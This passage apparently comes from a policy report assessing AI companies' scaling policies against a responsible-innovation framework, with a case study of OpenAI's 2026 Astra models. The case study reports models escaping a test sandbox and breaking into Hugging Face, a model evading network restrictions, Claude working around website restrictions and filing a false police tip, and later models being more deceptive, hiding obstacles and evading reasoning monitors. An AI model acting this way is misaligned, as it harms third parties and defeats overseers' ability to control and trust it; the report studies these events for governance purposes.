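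These exercises have almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses to METR's reviews. They were much more open, and they had some influence on the rules they examined. But participants voted on short statements or ranked answers, without the long discussion of evidence that might have changed their minds. The organisers had also chosen the subject beforehand. Participants could influence how a model should respond to a user, but not whether the company should build the model or what capability threshold should make the company stop.

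When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it moved part of the subject to the Model Spec, which is more open to public influence. The public therefore has a better chance of influencing OpenAI's rules on persuasion than its rules on biological weapons, but only because persuasion no longer has a threshold that could hold back a release.

The companies have at least shown that they can recruit a large group of ordinary people, get usable answers from them and change a document as a result. They could put a question about acceptable risk to a similar group and give it more time to deliberate.

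### A complaint from mathematicians

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that AI companies are harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They see solving a problem as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

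People can make this complaint without fearing a catastrophe. The mathematicians were asking what the work is for and who decides what counts as success in their field, much as participants in the British dialogues had asked scientists about their aims. The mathematicians are also an affected group with obvious expertise, so a company could not easily dismiss them as uninformed.

None of the scaling policies has an obvious place for the complaint. Damage to a scholarly discipline would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and the company's invitation to "other stakeholders" covers only the assessment of systemic risks and of safeguards against them. Anthropic's procedure for reporting breaches is for its own staff. Google DeepMind has the loosest wording. The company may engage outside actors to inform its "responsible development and deployment practices", and these could include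 mathematicians if it chose to invite them.

The part of Anthropic's Risk Report that weighs benefits against risks is probably the best place to include outside views. If the company counted newly solved mathematical problems as a benefit to the world, the opinion of leading mathematicians that this kind of work harms their field would be relevant. But Anthropic does not have to ask the people who are supposed to benefit whether they agree.

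A defender of the policies could reasonably reply that a document about pandemics and cyberattacks is the wrong place to discuss the future of mathematics. The signatories also hardly needed a formal channel, because a joint statement by 25 Fields medallists attracts attention by itself. Illustrators or call-centre workers with a similar complaint would find it harder to be heard. Legislators and regulators can take up such complaints, but a company that relied on them would hear about many problems late. A channel separate from the policies would be enough, as long as someone with authority over the company's research had to reply.

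### Whether experts should decide alone

The case for leaving these decisions to experts is strongest where the information is dangerous. A full account of how a model could help someone make a pathogen might help a reader make one. OpenAI points out in its governance framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Even a well-meaning public panel would increase the number of people who could leak such material.

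The evidence is also difficult to assess. METR did not look closely into Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. It also did not review the chapters on chemical and biological weapons. If professional evaluators have to limit their reviews like this, a citizens' jury would have little to add on whether a test had detected a particular ability. It would also struggle to keep up with how quickly companies release new models.

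These are good reasons for experts to decide what a model can do, but weaker reasons for them to decide how much danger other people should accept. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe only if it has thousands of victims or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the law, counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as a systemic risk. Both thresholds may suit their purposes, but no laboratory study could establish that one of them is right.

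Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and writes that safeguards should be proportionate, "thus balancing safety with innovation". How much safety to give up for innovation is a question of values, the kind that Pidgeon and colleagues, writing about SPICE, thought only society could settle.

People can discuss whether a risk is worth taking without seeing hazardous details such as laboratory steps. They need to know roughly how likely a disaster is, how bad it could be, who would suffer and what everyone would gain from going ahead. They would also have to hear from experts who disagree. A jury that had seen only Anthropic's summary of its survey, without METR's criticisms, would have had too much confidence in the survey.

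A jury might not choose well, or more cautiously than the companies do. Participants might care more about cheaper medicines than about a remote chance of a pandemic. A company could also stage a consultation to win approval for a decision it had already made. A fair arrangement would leave the testing to specialists, ask a varied group of outsiders how much risk is acceptable before the company sets or loosens a threshold, and require the company to publish a reply. Anthropic could try this on a small scale if the Trust requested a review of the section on benefits and approved a panel that included people from outside the field of AI testing. The company would first have to relax its rule on reviewers' expertise.

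By this test, Anthropic partly meets the standard for inclusion. Outsiders have had a real part in checking its reasoning, but they come from a narrow group and usually get involved late, and the company doesn't have to consult them about its aims. OpenAI also partly meets the standard, with fewer written guarantees. Its Model Spec consultation is the most recent of the public exercises, but it had no bearing on the Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind barely gets the same rating, because Google gave METR access to its internal models in early 2026. Judged on the text of its framework alone, Google DeepMind would count as neglecting inclusion.

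## Responsiveness: what makes a company change course

A company can test carefully, consult widely and still carry on as planned. Scaling policies should make this harder because they link test results to actions, though some of those links are much firmer than others.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the bluntest instruction. Its safeguards for models at the Critical level are incomplete, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them. At the High level, OpenAI can keep developing the model but cannot release it until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

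Anthropic's table of thresholds lists work for the company to do while it carries on, and contains no instruction to stop. For example, if a model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop novel biological weapons, Anthropic will extend its existing safeguards to more kinds of request. It will also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and send policymakers proposals for early detection and response.

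| Threshold crossed | What the company must do | What it aims or expects to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve a specific set of safeguards | Meet its own industry-wide standard |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply safeguards at least that strong to more uses | No stated expectation of meeting the industry-wide standard |
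| Anthropic: models that could sabotage important work | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in its Risk Reports | Meet its own industry-wide standard |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Carry out security research, log all critical AI development and publish reports | Lead the industry in reducing risk, with no guaranteed level of safety |
| OpenAI: High | Secure the model during development and minimise the risk before release | Use outside testers when available and feasible |
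| OpenAI: Critical | Minimise the risk during development, and halt until it has specified how | Update the framework before any model gets this far |
| Google DeepMind: alert threshold or critical level | Draw up a response plan | Choose safeguards in proportion to the risk |

Some entries in the middle column are less binding than they look. Anthropic draws part of its plan from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are not hard commitments, so a sentence that begins "we will" may describe a goal the company can miss as long as it reports the failure. Anthropic does say it will try not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it.

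OpenAI lists its order to halt in a column of "guidelines", and its Safety Advisory Group must try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticises the central promise to minimise a risk "sufficiently", because the word could fit any level of danger and OpenAI does not specify how sure it has to be.

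Vague wording has a practical defence. Anthropic used to list the controls that future models would need, but stopped because it found the lists too rigid. It now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about its safeguards. This lets the company adopt better methods as they appear, but it is much harder for outsiders to judge the strength of an argument than to check a list of controls.

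### When Anthropic promises to delay

Anthropic makes its only definite promises to delay in an appendix about its competitors. Two of the appendix's three scenarios can lead to a delay, and both require a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated AI research. A model that crosses only the threshold for novel biological weapons would not qualify.

The first scenario is "Anthropic in the lead". Suppose Anthropic builds a model that could replace all its research staff, and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one for a year. It cannot yet show that someone who stole the model's weights would be unable to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. Eight months later, its security is still inadequate, but a competitor turns out to be only weeks behind. Because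 Anthropic no longer has a significant lead, it can stop waiting, even though its model is as dangerous as before.

In the second scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can argue convincingly that the catastrophic risk is contained. If there are two such competitors and both protect their models better than Anthropic does, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall level of protection and delay until it can. If a third competitor then has an equally capable model but cannot make a convincing argument, the condition is no longer met. Anthropic's promise to do so lapses, even though its own safeguards have not improved.

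In the third scenario, "general upleveling", a competitor might, for example, introduce a monitoring system that catches far more requests for weapons advice than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could build an equivalent for the same cost or less. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match the competitor's results, but it can keep releasing models in the meantime.

Anthropic's promises to delay follow a coherent idea, which is to wait where waiting would not give a careless rival the lead. But neither promise applies in a close race that includes one careless company, which is probably the race people should worry about most. The promises also depend on clear or strong evidence about what other companies are doing in private, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

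Outside the scenarios, the company writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This wording allows the company to pause but does not require it to.

### When OpenAI may lower its safeguards

OpenAI's clause about competitors, by contrast, allows the company to do less. If another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that type of risk. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support this.

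Suppose a competitor releases a model that will help almost any novice who asks about known pathogens. OpenAI's filters block nearly all such requests, but they also block some students and vaccine researchers. Attackers can now use the competitor's model, so OpenAI's filters prevent less harm than before. OpenAI could relax its biological safeguards, but not its safeguards against cyberattacks. If the competitor blocked one dangerous request in ten, a filter that blocked two in ten would still be more protective. Only OpenAI's own judgement about the overall risk would prevent such a large drop in protection.

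Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it. The forum post is more favourable. It welcomes the public acknowledgement and the promise to stay ahead of the competitor, and suggests the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. It expresses doubt that OpenAI would keep the promise, but argues that a public promise is better than none.

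A competitor's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI does not apply the conditions about public acknowledgement and staying more protective to that judgement. A careless competitor could therefore make the same safeguards look more acceptable without OpenAI announcing any change in its requirements.

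### Whether pausing alone makes the world less safe

Both companies think one developer's restraint achieves less when others show none, and Anthropic gave this as its main reason for rewriting its policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, developed the argument in two essays in autumn 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Amodei now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

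Amodei does not want Anthropic to gain that time alone. Of his three steps, Anthropic committed only to the first, giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. He notes that some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

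By November, Amodei was calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Amodei also thinks a leading company can move its rivals towards better practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. His account is an interested party's recollection, and showing that the good influence outweighs the acceleration would take much stronger evidence.

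OpenAI has moved towards coordination as well. In September, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that OpenAI's chief executive wanted the industry to put egos and competition aside and suggested a joint plan might come soon. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards and supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also says that continuing to build smarter AI is imperative.

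Some critics would pause first and negotiate afterwards. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Stopping AI research and development as soon as possible would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, Lifland would restart development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

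Lifland agrees with the companies that a pause cannot last unless others join it. They disagree over whether restraint should come before or after an agreement. Nobody knows whether China would treat an American pause as a sign of good faith or a chance to catch up. But if every developer waits for the others to agree, the careful ones may behave much like the careless ones for years.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, objects to who is making the decision. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei's sincerity would not settle this, because even a sincere chief executive has a financial interest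 in concluding that his company should keep going.

The argument against pausing unilaterally is much stronger for a long halt in development than for a short delay. A competitor can gain little in a few weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A company also loses less of its technical lead by holding back a finished product than by stopping research. The companies' argument therefore gives them little reason to refuse short delays while they fix a known problem.

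### When Anthropic has changed course

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, its strongest model at the time. The safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find ways around the classifiers, and tighter security for the model's weights.

Anthropic acted on ambiguous biology results. It had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for known weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. It later discussed results of this kind when it rewrote its policy.

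Anthropic released Opus 4 on the day it announced the safeguards, so adding them caused no visible delay. It could move this quickly because it had prepared the classifiers before it was sure it needed them, which is the main practical benefit of setting a threshold in advance. Anthropic continues to pay for the classifiers' computing power and for staff to test them, and the classifiers block some legitimate users' harmless questions about biology.

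Eight days earlier, Anthropic had made the security part of ASL-3 easier to meet. The old version required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version did not require protection against any sophisticated insider or any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic explained that the danger came from large numbers of people getting unrestricted access, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the classifiers than through theft by one of a few employees. This is plausible for weapons made by amateurs. But a company that relaxes a standard just before it has to meet it can expect suspicion, and Anthropic did not need an outsider's consent to make the change.

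The second change, in October 2026, followed unintended actions by Claude on real websites. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, Anthropic reported that some of these actions were on sites run by US government agencies, and that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

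This response was broad but slow. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which the site's operators marked as spam. *Fortune* reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The direct harm was small, but the police had an interest in knowing about it and depended on Anthropic to find the false tip and tell them.

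The suspension probably also made some tests less realistic. Many people use Claude as an agent that works on live websites, and a copy of a website may not produce the same behaviour. Anthropic accepted that drawback for every internal evaluation, not only those that had gone wrong. This was a serious response to a minor harm, and no capability threshold had triggered it.

A third and larger change came seven weeks later. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic had already planned, in its October Roadmap, a policy framework on the speed of AI development to go with measures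 against dangerous releases.

The pause is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back its products while competitors continue, but weaker evidence that its scaling policy works. On 2 December Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy, which leaves a general pause on releases largely to the company's discretion. A pause on general release also does not stop a company from using new models in its own research, so it protects the public from misuse of those models but does much less about AI systems that speed up the development of their successors.

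### Whether outsiders can start, stop or redirect anything

These decisions show that Anthropic reacts to new evidence, sometimes before anyone has been hurt. They don't by themselves show whether it also answers to people outside the company by explaining itself to them and considering their values.

The three policies give outsiders little power to start a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can require an external review, but the Trust is part of the company's governance. None of the policies gives the public, users or people affected by an incident a right to demand a review or a reply. Legislators can demand more, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework with their requirements in mind.

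The scaling policies do not give outsiders power to stop a model either. Reviewers can publish their objections after reading a Risk Report. Anthropic's embedded evaluators can check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison helps describe their access but overstates their power, because a bank supervisor works for a public authority that can order the bank to change.

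Both companies have proposed stronger outside checks. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation modelled on the American aviation regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse a release, whereas the outside evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block one. Anthropic is therefore asking the state to take a kind of control that Anthropic's own policy gives to no one outside the company. A private reviewer would lack a government's democratic authority, but Anthropic could still agree to wait for its review before releasing a model.

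Outsiders have been most successful at changing technical details. Readers' objections contributed to Anthropic's new wording for its threshold on automated research, and METR found a miscount in a staff survey. Outsiders have had much less influence over what the companies are trying to do. The SPICE team, by contrast, cancelled its balloon test partly because people objected to the purpose of the research. An outsider who thinks nobody should automate AI research can write to Anthropic, but the company has no procedure through which that objection could delay a training run.

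Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each partly meet the standard for responsiveness. Anthropic changes its conduct when the evidence changes and usually explains why, but it answers to outsiders mainly on technical matters. OpenAI has the firmest written order to stop, although its own leaders decide what the order requires. Google DeepMind's rating has the least support, because it rests on a written process for making response plans rather than on any change of course considered here. Anthropic could come closest to the full standard by letting its embedded evaluators, or a more varied panel, extend a delay until they were satisfied, as the SPICE panel could.

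## A worked case: OpenAI's Astra models from July to November 2026

OpenAI stopped and restarted parts of its own work several times between July and November 2026, and no outsider had the power to extend any of the delays. During that time, its models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI also gave a model its highest danger rating for the first time, released that model, and shelved the next one. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in how these events were portrayed.

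### The breach

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards to measure the full risk, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October. The models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and, without being told to, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

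OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cyberattacks. Astra, a stronger model then in development, was not involved.

A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which also reports that the models got into the systems of a Modal Labs customer. OpenAI began a security response on 5 July after an internal service failed, but employees did not find the important clues in company logs until the weekend of 18 July. OpenAI and Hugging Face were not in contact until about 20 July. By then Hugging Face had called in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

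OpenAI was not running its closer monitoring on the research model. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

After the breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

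### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI first warned the public about Astra on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused any Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it used tools.

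On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and announced that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also described a new monitoring system, in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

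The monitoring requires additional computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the models it covers. This is a substantial amount, though much less than a fifth of OpenAI's total computing.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and rated Astra Critical on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In separate expert assessments, it also found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI seems to have resolved any doubt on the side of caution.

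In the same post, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for the model to be released. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also set traps based on the July breach to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol attempted this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests without its usual cyber safeguards, so the figures do not describe normal use.

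The company released the model within days as GPT-6 Astra. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

### The second escape and the shelved model

On 20 September a research model in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of protection.

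This was a great improvement on July, when OpenAI took weeks to work out what had happened. But staff still took two and a half hours after the alert to stop the September task. If the alert concerned a critical security boundary, they missed OpenAI's own 30-minute deadline by about two hours. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Work now stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, but otherwise someone still has to give the order.

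On 28 September, during the second pause, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

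GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that it took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most alignment tests, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoting the system card, noted that the new model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings weaken the case for relying on traps and monitoring, which OpenAI had emphasised as evidence since August.

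### The disputed team and the unfinished framework

In mid-August the *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the *Financial Times* had also described a division of the work by subject, so the two accounts agree on that point.

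The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a distinct team still existed. Specialists inside research groups may understand the models better than a separate team would, but they may also be less likely to notice a danger that no single specialism covers, such as a cyber test that turns into a problem of controlling the model. No published evidence shows which effect was stronger. The reorganisation can't have caused the breach, which happened before the reported change.

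OpenAI had not published its promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework by early December. The closest thing to a replacement is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. It describes three stages for a model (research, internal use and public release), with a safety review before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

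### What the threshold caught and missed

The Astra case shows the benefit of setting thresholds in advance. OpenAI had defined the Critical level more than a year earlier, so in August its staff could concentrate on the evidence instead of arguing about where to set the threshold. They also tightened the rules before they were sure the model had crossed that threshold.

The breach came from another model, at a stage where the framework requires less. The research model's size suggests, but does not prove, that it was about as dangerous as Sol. If so, it was only at the High level, where the framework required little to stop a model from acting on its own during a test. OpenAI could have monitored it closely anyway, which would have been its best chance to learn that its estimate of the model's abilities was too low. Instead, the company used that estimate to decide how closely to watch the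 model.

The test itself added to the danger, because the more realistic OpenAI makes such a test, the more harm an escape can cause. The SPICE engineers did not face this problem, since their test involved only 150 litres of water. OpenAI's effort to anticipate risks therefore needed its own safeguards.

### What OpenAI questioned, and whom it asked

OpenAI examined its methods in public. It published a 37-page technical report on the breach, admitted that its monitoring had not covered all training runs with tools, and called the incident a "warning shot". It also concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The company was therefore questioning the framework itself, which was built largely around the decision to release a model, rather than only checking whether staff had followed the rules.

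Other assumptions got less attention. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, but it did not explain what would happen if the defending models had the same faults as the attacking ones. It also justified Astra's cyber abilities by arguing that they would help defenders fix flaws before attackers found them. That may well be true, and OpenAI was reporting the two previously unknown flaws found in its tests to the people who maintain the software. But in its three posts on Astra in August and early September, OpenAI did not consider whether it should have built a model with such abilities, or how a hospital with one overworked security employee would keep up with the repairs.

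Outsiders contributed mostly to the investigation. The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI, while METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period included many of the key events, but not the alert of 27 June or the days before OpenAI and Hugging Face made contact. The reviewers were therefore better placed to explain what the models did than to judge why OpenAI took so long to notice.

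METR and Redwood staff also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, METR reported several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring and found that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored when testing began. OpenAI had said in August that frontier runs of this kind had been a focus of its monitoring. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they describe different systems.

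OpenAI promised that government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" would test Astra. These groups could find dangers that the company had overlooked. But OpenAI chose the safety organisations, and it announced no consultation with the public or with the kinds of organisation a cyberattack would hurt.

### Who decided when work could resume

Although the framework required a halt at the Critical level, OpenAI halted only some of Astra's development and continued the rest under stricter controls. It announced that Astra had reached that level in the same post in which it declared the safeguards sufficient, so it never publicly described a Critical model as lacking adequate protection.

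OpenAI's handling of the large training run followed the same pattern. On 18 August it was holding the run back to gather more evidence that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked. It restarted the run ten days later and told the public four days after that. The evidence may have been excellent, but OpenAI had not published a standard that outsiders could use to judge whether ten days were enough.

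SPICE's panel did not make the final decision either. It advised the research councils on whether the balloon test should proceed and on what conditions (Fondazione Bassetti, 2013). But while OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject their Safety Advisory Group's advice, the SPICE scientists could not do the same with the panel's advice.

Still, OpenAI did change course. It reported great cost and delays to its research, kept many jobs paused until it had moved them to safer systems, and gave up a planned product. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is the strongest example, because OpenAI cited the model's behaviour rather than a new level of dangerous ability. OpenAI has also proposed that governments jointly work out when development should slow or stop, but in these months it applied only its own standards.

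### Astra before the SPICE panel

Suppose a panel like the one for SPICE had met on 1 September to decide whether OpenAI could release Astra. The verdicts below are this report's, based on what OpenAI had published by that day. They follow the SPICE panel's practice of marking incomplete work as pending.

| SPICE criterion | Likely result for Astra | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, with the main risks managed | Pending | Strong results in OpenAI's own tests, but no system card or published outside results yet |
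| Complies with regulations | Probably passed | OpenAI's own account of how its practices match Californian and EU requirements |
| Nature and purpose clearly explained | Passed | Detailed public posts on Astra's abilities, its intended use by defenders and the remaining risks |
| Future uses and effects described, with a way to review them | Pending | Limited access and continued monitoring, but little on effects beyond cyber harm |
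| A way to learn what the public and stakeholders think | Pending | Work with governments, industry and chosen experts, but no public consultation |

The pass on regulation is the least certain, because a panel would have wanted confirmation from someone other than OpenAI. The panel might also have asked about the FBI's involvement after the breach, even though Astra was a different model.

Like SPICE, Astra would have passed two criteria, but safety would not have been one of them. A panel could see immediately that SPICE's water spray was harmless, but checking OpenAI's claims would have required specialists and access to the model. OpenAI explained itself more clearly than the SPICE team had by the time of SPICE's review.

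Waiting for a panel's verdict would have delayed the release, perhaps by weeks, and left defenders longer without a tool that finds flaws in their software. The panel might reasonably have approved early access for defenders and held back general release until it had read the system card and outside test results. OpenAI did stage access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, but it decided the order and timing itself.

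### Whether some dimensions are enough without the others

According to Disruptor League's *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), a summary of the paper by Stilgoe and colleagues, they argue that an institution must integrate the four dimensions for the process to work well. The July breach supports this for three of the four: anticipation, reflexivity and responsiveness. OpenAI had anticipated that models might become dangerous at cyberattacks, but it did not question its low estimate of one model's ability, so the monitoring that could have prompted a quick response was not running. Because of this weakness in reflexivity, OpenAI lost much of the benefit of anticipation and had little to respond to until the damage was done.

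The same connection helped OpenAI in September. The company had questioned its assumption that isolation could contain a capable model and had therefore extended its monitoring. When a model got out again, staff knew within minutes and could investigate before anything worse happened. OpenAI had not foreseen the weakness that the model used, but the extended monitoring could detect an escape anyway.

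Inclusion is harder to defend on this evidence. OpenAI made its most useful fixes without consulting the public, and a citizens' panel would probably not have spotted a gap in how OpenAI monitored training runs. METR and Redwood found such gaps, so including more specialists earlier might have helped. That supports outside testing, which the companies already accept in principle, more than the broad public deliberation that Stilgoe and colleagues want.

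A defender of OpenAI could go further and argue that the case disproves the claim. The company identified a Critical model, strengthened its safeguards, shelved a later model that behaved badly and released a better one, all with little public involvement. The main weakness of this argument is that it considers only events from August onward. In July, Hugging Face and the Modal Labs customer bore part of the risk of a test they had no say in. Companies in their position would not have needed to understand reinforcement learning to ask OpenAI to monitor any test involving cyberattacks closely and call them promptly if a model got out.

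## Whether the framework fits private companies

The framework assumes a public funder like EPSRC, which chooses what to fund and can attach conditions to the money. EPSRC could make the SPICE scientists wait for a panel's decision because it was paying for their balloon, but Hugging Face had no such power over OpenAI. A public funder could also expect academics to publish their results and, usually, to have no large financial stake in them.

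SPICE's patent application caused trouble because it broke the expectation that the people running a test have no commercial interest in it. At an AI company, executives, investors and many employees stand to gain if a model sells. If a commercial interest were enough to discredit a test, no frontier developer could run a credible one. Anyone applying the framework to these companies therefore has to accept such interests as normal and find someone else to fill the funder's role.

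*Why Responsible Innovation* (Von Schomberg, 2019) describes the division of labour between state and market under which companies usually work. The state checks a product's safety, quality and efficacy before authorising it, but leaves its benefits to the market, where a product succeeds if people buy it. When a state funds research into a particular technology, however, it has to decide that the technology deserves encouragement. Questions about purpose therefore come up naturally when a public body awards a grant, but rarely when a company launches a product.

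### The debate about responsible innovation in business

Most early research on responsible innovation dealt with academic laboratories, although most innovation takes place in companies. Blok and Lemmens (2015), in *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation*, criticised this gap and gave three reasons to doubt that the idea could work.

The people who are supposed to deliberate disagree about what the problem is, and some have far more power than others to define it. The definition affects who gets funding. A government that sees sustainability as replacing scarce materials in products will fund different companies than one that wants to change how a whole industry works.

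Secrecy is another obstacle. A company profits from knowing things that its rivals do not, so Blok and Lemmens call the demand for full transparency naive. They add that a company may even want to widen the gap between what it knows and what outsiders know, because investors and governments that cannot check its claims may support it based on exaggerated ones. Responsibility is also hard to share. The investor alone decides whether the likely reward justifies the risk, and a campaign group that joins a project may lose credibility if the product turns out badly.

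Their last reason is that nobody can foresee enough of an innovation's consequences. Many different stakeholders helped develop biofuels, which seemed renewable and clean. Farmers then grew more crops for fuel, food prices rose, and people in developing countries suffered most.

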